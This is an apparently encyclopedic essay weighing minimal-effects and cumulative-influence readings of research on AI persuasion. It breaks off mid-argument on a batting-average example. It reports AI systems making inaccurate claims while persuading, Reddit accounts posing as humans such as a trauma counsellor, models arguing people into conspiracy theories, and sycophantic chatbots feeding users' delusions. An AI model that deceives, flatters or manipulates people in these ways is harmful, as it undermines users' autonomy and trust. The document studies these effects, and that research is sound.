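# Does AI persuasion add up? Minimal-effects and cumulative-influence readings of the evidence

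## The question and the experiments behind it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do by communicating with them. It mostly involves large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on huge amounts of text and produce fluent replies. Mass persuasion used to mean sending everybody much the same speech, leaflet or advertisement, because arguing with people one at a time took too many hours of human work. A chatbot can argue with millions of people separately and answer each person's objections. Researchers now agree fairly well on how one such conversation changes people's survey answers, but they disagree about what this implies outside the survey.

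A schoolteacher might talk to a chatbot every day for a year. Most days she wants a lesson plan or a recipe, some days advice about a quarrel with her sister, and now and then an explanation of a tax proposal. Like her, around a quarter of surveyed US adults and over half of surveyed UK adults report daily use, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated chatbot sessions. On the minimal-effects reading, she ends the year with roughly the same desires and beliefs she would have had anyway. She seldom asks for political argument, she hears plenty of it from other people, and her firmest views rest on things a chat does not affect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world.

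The cumulative-influence reading concerns the combined effect of the same teacher's conversations. By December she has had several hundred, perhaps with a system that has stored details of her job, her family and her worries. An effect too small to detect in any one conversation could still matter if the next conversation came before it had worn off, and an experiment that stopped after one conversation would miss this. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a December 2025 talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Gausen said that influence "accumulates with time and can increase over repeated exposure". This was a premise of the talk, and the political persuasion results it presented came from a study of individual conversations.

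### How a single-exposure experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from single-exposure experiments, randomised studies in which each person sees one message or has one conversation before the researchers measure attitudes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these. Its procedure is typical enough to illustrate the others.

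The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants passed a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model, and gave some facts about themselves. Each then received one political issue at random and rated their agreement with three statements about it, from 0 to 100. The average of the three ratings was the first measurement. Participants also wrote a few sentences explaining their view.

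Participants were then randomly assigned to a persuasion group or a control group. In the persuasion group, a model was instructed to move the participant toward a fixed stance on the issue. The control group had no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison with a placebo conversation, in which control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Both groups therefore had a text conversation, but only one group encountered an argument. In the *Science* study, a persuasive conversation had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. Participants earned their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

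Everyone then answered the same three questions again. Political scientists now routinely recommend asking identical questions before and after, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, an earlier experiment on immigration and school policy, also uses this method.

The change within the persuasion group is not yet the effect. People give slightly different answers the second time for all sorts of reasons, including having just spent ten minutes thinking about their opinions. Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group finishes at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is 10 points, the gap between the two finishing averages. In practice the researchers estimate it with a regression, which in its simplest form is

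final attitude = a + b × first attitude + τ × treated + error

where "treated" is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for the controls, and τ (tau) is the effect. Random assignment is what makes τ trustworthy. The first measurement makes it precise, because people differ from one another far more than a conversation moves any of them, and the regression takes most of those differences out.

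τ is the effect of being assigned to the persuasion group, so it averages over everyone assigned, including people who left at the first opportunity. This hardly matters in a paid session, where nearly everyone assigned a conversation has one, but it will matter a great deal for the teacher, who can close the chat window.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually report these effects in percentage points. An effect of ten points means that the average rating rose by ten on a 0 to 100 scale, not that ten people in every hundred changed sides. The average rises by ten whether everyone moves by ten or a quarter of people move by forty and the rest stay put. People who switch sides therefore have to be counted separately, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the 2026 experiments. Of the people who opposed a stance beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34%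 after talking to the various kinds of human persuader.

Other studies use five-point scales or yes-or-no questions. To compare results across studies, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in the sample. A ten-point shift is 0.33 SD on an issue where answers have an SD of 30 points, and 0.5 SD where the SD is 20. Answers to a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly have an SD of 50 points, so a third of an SD is a swing of about 17 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, reports its effects in SDs of an index of opinion on universal basic income.

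All these units measure attitudes, meaning reported support or opposition. The dispute is also about preferences, meaning what a person wants or would choose, which can easily differ from attitudes. The teacher might rate a higher fuel tax at 65 and still vote for the party that promises to cut the tax, because she cares more about something else on the ballot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) distinguishes attitudes from intentions and behaviour, and ten of the twelve comparisons it pooled measured attitudes.

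Behaviour in an experiment comes closer to a preference, since people have to give something up to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models talked to 14,779 UK adults about one of eight causes, then invited them to sign a real petition with their name and email address or to donate money. The conversations substantially increased both kinds of action. But effects on attitudes and effects on actions can be uncorrelated, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in summarising that work, and the fact-heavy conversations that shift attitudes most have less effect on political action. A ten-point shift in attitude is therefore a poor predictor of what somebody will do. Policy scales also wouldn't measure whether the teacher had come to want a different job or a different sort of evening.

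### Where "small effects" came from

In most experiments before 2025, people read a text. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4% on average. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described the effects in early experiments with such texts as relatively small, "a few points on a scale of zero to 100".

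The description also rests on comparisons with human writers. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (Hedges' *g* = 0.02, a difference in standard deviations corrected for small samples). This shows only that AI and humans were about equally persuasive, which is compatible with both persuading a lot, although people sometimes cite this kind of result as evidence that AI persuades weakly. The average also hides much disagreement among the studies. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a one-off message, and GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote five of those seven. The result holds for what people read in 2022 and 2023, but it has little bearing on a current model that can hold a conversation.

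### What one conversation does now

The *Science* study tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people between December 2024 and May 2025. The best-known models moved attitudes by roughly ten points: 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok-3, and 8.6 for an older version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model, which let them measure how much conversation adds. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than its message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. This comparison is clean because it was made within one study with random assignment. Comparing the 6 or 7 points with the 2–4% of the GPT-3 period is much looser because the issues, countries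 and samples all differ, but it suggests that written messages have become more persuasive too.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. Instructions also mattered. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. In the conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training, instructions and personalisation, the average shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. Almost a third of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

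Personalisation, which means fitting a model's replies to what it knows about a user, added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The estimate is precise, and it counts against the view that tailoring is the main source of AI influence. However, the models had little information to work with. They had a participant's first rating, the short written explanation and, in some versions, nine further items such as age, party and education. No participant had spent months talking to the model beforehand, so the result leaves open how much more persuasive a model would be if the teacher had confided in it for a year.

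Elections are a harder test, because voters have usually heard a good deal about the candidates already. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran their experiments before national elections in three countries and published the results in *Nature* the same day as the *Science* paper. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages, over about six minutes, with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2–3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two toward Trump. The shifts averaged about ten points in Canada and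 Poland, and were between 10 and 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The same technique yields two points or fourteen depending on the subject, probably because people know more about some subjects than others. Earlier campaign research, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the *Science* paper, found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and by the late summer of 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump. This supports the view that settled political loyalties barely move, but persuasion could still have larger effects on the many questions where people have no settled view.

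These effects are large compared with those of other political communication. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, but that figure is in votes and the chatbot figure is in points on a rating scale, so the ratio between them means little. Smithsonian magazine reports a fairer comparison from the researchers: professionally made video advertisements on policy issues shift opinion by about 4.5 points, roughly half as much as a conversation does. However, people who see an advertisement have usually not agreed to sit through it, while participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them and stayed to listen.

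### Against expert persuaders

If conversation itself is what persuades people, a good human talker should be as persuasive as an AI system. The 2026 experiments tested this in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Participants talked by text with a partner and did not learn whether it was a human or an AI system. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

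| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect against the placebo chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
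| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight further hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 or 14 points. In the two debater studies, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for every human persuader, 318 estimates in all, and none exceeded the AI average. The coaching tool let debaters reread their old transcripts and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

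Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the most informative condition, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged about the same length as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. People kept talking to the slowed-down AI for as many turns as before, so boredom does not explain the drop. But the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

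With the handicap, the AI tied with the coached debaters but kept most of its effect, still moving people by nine or ten points. Without it, the AI outperformed experts because it delivered a large volume of material at once. The teacher would ordinarily get the same kind of long, instant reply from a chatbot.

The last experiment again measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the placebo chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Because people gave up real money, this is better evidence about their preferences than any rating, although the sum was small and they had just received it.

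### The months that nobody observed

At ten minutes a day, the teacher spends about sixty hours a year with her chatbot. The conversations in the studies above lasted six to fourteen minutes. Some participants in the 2026 experiments returned for several sessions, but each session within a study covered a new issue, so they didn't hear a second round of argument on the same one. Researchers contacted participants again after a month in the *Science* and *Nature* studies, and after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments, but these follow-ups measured how much of one conversation's effect remained, with no further persuasion by the researchers in between.

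The experiments also differ from the teacher's year in ways that adding hours would not change. A researcher chose the subject, instructed the model to take a side, and paid the participant to stay. The teacher picks her own subjects, mostly lesson plans. She gets far more conversation than a participant but very probably far less argument per hour, and the single-exposure results don't show which difference has the larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of the first.

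## The case for the minimal-effects reading

The schoolteacher spends hours with her chatbot, but it rarely argues for anything. Proponents of the minimal-effects reading consider this the main fact about her year. Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that chatbots move opinions by about ten points in experiments. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard parts are getting people's attention and then shifting views they already hold. Tadepalli makes the same point in a subtitle: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

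Both writers use "persuasion" fairly narrowly. Simon means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes deception. Simon also expects the same obstacles to limit good uses, such as persuading people to quit smoking. Tadepalli considers only politics and social media, and sets aside cases such as an AI system that runs a platform and tilts its recommendations.

### An older claim and a current one

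Sceptics used to say that each exposure to AI persuasion does little. In a study published in March 2025, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested single messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. According to Bocconi University's summary, they concluded that making models bigger would probably not transform persuasion by itself. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raised the possibility that language models would add next to nothing because advertisers, campaigners and governments had spent so long refining their techniques.

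The experiments with live conversation have largely overtaken this version. Simon and Tadepalli defend a different claim, that a conversation can have a large effect but that people seldom have such conversations outside a study. In its simplest form the claim is a multiplication:

average effect on everyone approached = share who have the conversation × average effect on those who do

The average effect of approaching people for a conversation with an AI is the share who have the conversation multiplied by its effect on them, assuming that people who ignore the approach don't change their views at all. In a paid session the share is close to 100%, so a conversation that shifts participants' views by ten points produces an average effect of about ten points. If one person in a hundred has the conversation, the average is a tenth of a point. The UK AI Security Institute is behind the largest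 experiments, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear how far people will enter such long, fact-heavy discussions voluntarily.

Evidence that people have started having these conversations of their own accord would therefore weaken the current claim considerably, whereas a larger effect per conversation weakens it only slightly.

### Why a good argument may change little

The full case has five steps. Scarce attention, settled views and competing messages are obstacles for every persuader, human or machine. The user's control over the subject is an obstacle only for chatbots. Distrust of a biased source also affects every persuader, though AI systems may face an extra penalty when people recognise them as AI.

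Persuasion first requires attention. Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because people sign up, give their time to a long exchange and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to keep people from closing the door. AI makes arguments nearly free to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a reply, as one would expect if reaching people accounts for a large part of the total.

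Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot usually discusses whatever the user brings up, and many people don't bring up politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. Still, a large minority do ask about politics at least sometimes. The minimal-effects reading also requires conversations on other subjects to be mostly free of influence, which researchers can check using chat logs.

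Simon considers settled views an even harder obstacle. The small shifts on Harris and Trump in the election experiments fit this. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This argument is weaker because participants in the *Science* study signed up for paid work and then received an issue at random, so their willingness to take part is little evidence of how firmly they held a view on it.

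There is also some evidence that people resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought its position was hard-coded, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Few people care much about when they exercise, so the finding may not apply to issues like abortion or immigration. Still, studies of human persuaders may overestimate how much people resist AI.

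Rival messages matter because few people hear only one side for long. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. This is good evidence that AI persuasion can be undone, but the researchers made sure that the correction reached the people who needed it. Outside the experiment, the same person would have to receive an opposing message that was about as persuasive.

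The last step in the argument is that people discount a source once they notice its bias. A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on real and fake videos. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried one. The watchdog Midas Project found several hundred fake accounts posting in favour of letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli, who cites them, doubts that a stock phrase from an unknown account ever changed anybody's mind.

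This is the least secure step, because the penalty depends on people noticing. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In the conspiracy experiments, the model did not lose people's trust by misleading them. People it had argued into a theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than people it had argued out of one, and reported more trust in AI.

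### Advertisements and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside the laboratory, it should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the obvious place to look.

Campaigns did spend money on AI advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), a release from an academic tracker of political advertising, put the total at $137 million by mid-October. Tadepalli takes a later figure of at least $187 million from the tracker's 29 October release. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the same total and says it is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle. Deck also reports that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Tadepalli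 gives about 90% as the Republican share of the spending, which may differ from the share of advertisements.

Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertising. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in AI-made fakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

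However, these advertisements are poor evidence about chatbots. Making a video with AI saves a campaign money on actors and editors, but viewers still can't ask the video questions. The large effects in the experiments came from long, specific replies to one person's objections, so there was little reason to expect them from a 30-second film.

Text-message chatbots come much closer. Campaigns loaded a language model with approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day with voters. Tadepalli's best-known figure, that only 1.7% of targeted voters in one campaign responded at all, comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a report on campaigns that were trying the method.

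Other campaigns had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a virtual assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports the group's own figures of over 1.1 million recipients and over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms? There could be an AI bot behind it*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, gave a higher rate of 5–10%. The partner also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures can be right if people received several texts each.

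Most people who respond also don't stay in the conversation for long. Tadepalli writes that 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. The Vector Political partner gave NPR the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which could take a few minutes. The ten-text measure seems more likely to describe a typical campaign.

If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied all moved by ten points, as in the experiments, the average shift among everyone targeted would be 0.17 points. If only the 10–20% of repliers who stayed moved that far, the average shift would be 0.02 or 0.03 points. A campaign's conversations would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to make up for the 98% of voters who never reply.

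But the 1.7% reply rate is measured before the AI does any persuading. According to a Republican strategist in the NPR report, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over once somebody answers. The reply rate therefore depends on the opening line and on people's low opinion of campaign texts. One woman in Cleveland was getting up to five a day and felt "super, super annoyed". The rate is strong evidence that attention is scarce in that channel, but it can't show how persuasive the conversations were for the people who had them.

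### Influence operations

States and their contractors, who have fewer scruples than most campaigns, have also tried AI persuasion. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models. The first report covered five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. As Tadepalli recounts, none scored above 2, so none had found a real audience. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

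This is direct evidence for the attention step, since fluent text did nothing to attract readers. But the sample is only five operations from 2024, all of which OpenAI had caught. They used the models of that time, mostly to produce posts and comments, so the ratings shouldn't be generalized to better-equipped operators today.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are cautious about manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts. They report that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments, and warn more generally that evidence on AI risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They class influence and manipulation as malicious uses of AI, and cover risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter on systemic risks. The failures of campaigns and covert operations are relevant to malicious use, but much less relevant to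 the autonomy of someone like the teacher, whom nobody is targeting.

### Linch's mixed judgement

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between the two readings. It rates current AI persuasion somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. This is lower than experiments in which AI beat champion debaters might suggest, because the rating covers a much wider ability that includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping preferences and deceiving people. An AI system could be the best in the world at arguing by text and still be mediocre at most of these skills.

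The judgement also depends on how Linch weighs the evidence. The experiments point to the upper end of the range, but the apparent reach and impact of AI persuasion in the world seem too low for a professional-level persuader, "with some notable exceptions". Linch trusts this general impression more than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. There are reasons to discount the experiments. The donations that AI raised for Save the Children, for instance, were fractions of a pound. But a general impression is also soft evidence, and it reflects only the influence that people have noticed.

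One of Linch's own examples shows the difficulty. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those people had written for r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich later ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, through accounts that posed as people, including a trauma counsellor. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much more persuasive the AI was on the forum. Still, it persuaded people who weren't being paid to listen and didn't know it was AI. But the forum provided the attention that campaign texts lacked.

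In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) places AI influence well within the human range today but thinks it is reasonably likely to pass the human peak in the near future.

### From no visible trace to no influence

Tadepalli considers the overall election results the most compelling evidence. The argument is that if AI messages had changed minds, voters should have swung late toward the party that sent most of the messages, and the polls should have missed part of that swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

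That is reasonable evidence against a large, late effect of AI advertising. It can't rule out a small one, because an election has no control group. Turnout, the economy, the candidates and polling errors all affect the same four points, which could also include a half-point Republican gain from AI. In the Wisconsin race, the side with the chatbot won easily, but the result is little evidence that the chatbot helped. Even if one in ten of the 10,000 people who replied had switched sides, that would be a thousand votes in a lopsided contest.

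Comparing polls with election results can detect only influence that the polls missed, so the test also cannot detect slow change. If daily use of AI had moved opinion by two points over a year, the shift would have appeared in the polls as it happened, along with the effects of everything else that moved voters, and the result would have matched the polls.

Some influence also stays hidden until long afterwards. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recalls that in 2016 the Trump campaign appeared to shun data and lag in advertising. It later emerged that the campaign had relied heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data. (Whether that data changed many votes is another matter.)

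The larger gap is that people choose to use an assistant, whereas a campaign text comes from a stranger who wants something. The teacher opened her chatbot herself, and Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week. These people already give AI systems the attention that campaigns failed to get. A political text's failure to hold a stranger's attention is therefore very little evidence about how a remark affects someone who consults the system every morning.

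Simon and Tadepalli would probably answer that the other obstacles remain. The teacher uses her AI assistant because it helps with lesson plans, and if it began to push a cause, she might notice and go elsewhere. She would also still hear from colleagues, family and the news. They could add that most people would call an influence minimal if it were too small to show up in any election, and that anyone who believes in a large hidden effect should provide some evidence of it.

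Proponents of the minimal-effects reading have a good case on the burden of proof, at least against predictions of sudden mass persuasion, which should have had visible effects by now. Their argument about size is less convincing. A one-point drift across a whole electorate would be hidden by a four-point polling error but still be enough to decide a close race.

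## The case for the cumulative-influence reading

Proponents of the cumulative-influence reading think ordinary use of AI could produce this kind of slow drift without anybody running a campaign. Gausen defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. Simon defines persuasion much more narrowly, as giving reasons, so part of the disagreement is about which effects count. If the schoolteacher stops phoning her sister because the chatbot is easier to talk to, it has influenced her by Gausen's definition without persuading her by Simon's.

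Gausen adds that the strength of influence depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the setting, but that the most common automated tests examine only what the model writes. Such a test gives a persuasive paragraph the same result whether it is the first or the three hundredth that somebody has read. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, give two reasons why tests of single replies miss some harms. Some behaviour appears only after several turns, and other behaviour is harmful only when repeated. A chatbot can support the teacher by taking her side in one quarrel, but if it does so in forty, it may teach her that she is never at fault. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) makes the stronger claim that short-term and long-term harms differ in kind, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can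 notice the harm.

### A chatbot that moves toward the user

Users also influence the model. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that most studies ignore this and that small shifts could add up over many turns. They assigned each of 266 US adults one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for children. Two groups debated the issue for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side. A control group read a statement of the opposing case and could search the web.

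Jiang and colleagues found that ratings on a five-point scale changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 after a standard chat and 0.93 after a chat with a model that had personal information about the participant. They could not distinguish these differences from chance. They also prompted the model for a rating after the debate and found that its stance had moved by 1.2 points in the standard chats and 1.5 in the personalised ones, mostly toward the participant. Participants underestimated this shift.

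The result is weak evidence that conversation fails to persuade, because the control group also encountered an opposing argument and the measure does not distinguish hardened opinions from softened ones. It is better evidence that a model can drift toward its user's position even when instructed to disagree. Experiments that measure only the participant's attitude would miss this drift, which could matter a good deal over a year of conversations.

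### Four mechanisms

When people say that AI influence accumulates, they may mean that repeated arguments on one issue add up, that growing trust makes each argument stronger, that a user's changed views shape the next conversation, or that people gradually change whom they consult and what they think about. Writers often treat these as a single claim, but they predict different things.

The simplest way influence could accumulate is through repeated argument. If the teacher discussed the fuel tax every week with a chatbot that always favoured it, each conversation could add to what remained of the previous one's effect. People who had eight such conversations should then end up with views further from a control group's than people who had one. Their views on unrelated issues should not change, and the gap should start to close once the conversations stop. Jiang and colleagues found a hint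 of a ceiling: changes of stance became rarer as their debates went on, and the decline was steeper for people than for the model. Perhaps people who find an argument convincing do so early. But a ceiling within one sitting may not hold over months, because new events can supply new arguments.

Trust earned on one subject could make a chatbot more persuasive on another. A chatbot that has been right about recipes and lesson plans might be more convincing about the fuel tax, even if it has never mentioned tax before. If so, the same argument should move a long-standing user more than a newcomer, and trust should rise before attitudes change. In *Tailored to you*, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. But familiarity could also make a chatbot less persuasive, if people learned when to ignore it.

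*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. In one experiment, undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a model. The model argued for the correct answer on all of the first four questions or for a wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

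Students who learned the answers gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time if their model had been right four times, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong four times. Among students who got no feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. So a record of being right made the model much more persuasive, but only when students could see it.

Everyday use provides this sort of feedback on only some subjects. The teacher finds out whether the recipe worked but may never find out whether the chatbot was right about the tax. If trust gained from recipes carries over to politics, single-exposure experiments understate the influence of a familiar chatbot. The experiment doesn't show that trust carries over between subjects, because the students discussed similar questions throughout. Jones and colleagues also expected trust to start low and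 grow, but it started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. If newcomers already trust a chatbot this much, their trust has less room to grow.

Influence can also build up through feedback between the user and the model, which can compound even a small initial bias. Suppose the teacher suspects that a colleague is undermining her. She describes an incident in a way that reflects her suspicion, the chatbot agrees that the colleague sounds hostile, and she describes the next incident as more hostile. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) distinguishes four channels of influence in such an exchange. The chatbot's messages affect what the person writes later, the person's messages affect what the chatbot writes later, and each party's messages affect its own later ones.

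If there is feedback between users and models, people should move further in the direction they already leaned, so users of the same model who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Chat logs should also show users and models picking up each other's wording. An experiment that holds the model to one stance for one conversation is poorly suited to detecting these effects.

Much of the evidence for feedback comes from simulations. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which the user's paranoia increased the chatbot's and the chatbot's increased the user's. Another language model played the user, so the simulations didn't test whether a person's beliefs would change. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one inclined to agree with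 the user, can lead even a perfectly rational user to a confident false belief. Simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic reach such beliefs much less often, but some still do. These results show that the feedback loop is possible, but not how common it is among people who also have friends, colleagues and breaks between conversations.

A chatbot can change someone's habits without making any argument. The teacher might start taking her worries to the chatbot instead of to a friend, and gradually spend more time thinking about whatever the chatbot handles well. *Affective AI Safety* includes over-dependence and a reduced willingness to resolve conflicts with other people among the harms of prolonged exposure. The teacher's ratings on policy questions might not move at all, so researchers would have to look for the change in diaries, contact with other people and open-ended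 answers about what matters to her. Cultivation theory makes a related claim about television, that years of viewing shape people's picture of the world. Changed habits would also weaken the minimal-effects argument about rival messages, because the teacher would hear fewer of them.

Evidence about one mechanism is often weak evidence about another. If eight weeks of arguments about a tax had no more effect than one, that would be strong evidence against an effect from repeated argument, but would hardly count against an effect from changed habits. One person developing a delusion over months of chatting is likewise poor evidence that occasional remarks about tax will change opinion across a whole town. Proponents of the cumulative-influence reading need to say which mechanism they mean before the results come in. If they switch to another after every null result, no result could count against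 their reading. Researchers have begun to collect suitable data, such as *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of over 30,000 conversational turns gathered in several waves to study persuasion and trust over time.

### Small effects and batting averages

All four mechanisms could start from effects too small to notice. The classic argument for taking such effects seriously comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much a batter's skill explains about a single at-bat, where the batter either gets a hit or doesn't. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit. Abelson assumed that players' true averages have a mean of 0.270 and an SD of 0.025. The share of variance that skill explains is then

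variance in skill ÷ total variance = 0.025² ÷ (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.0032

or about a third of one percent. The total variance is so large because even excellent batters fail most of the time. Abelson put the question to staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25%.

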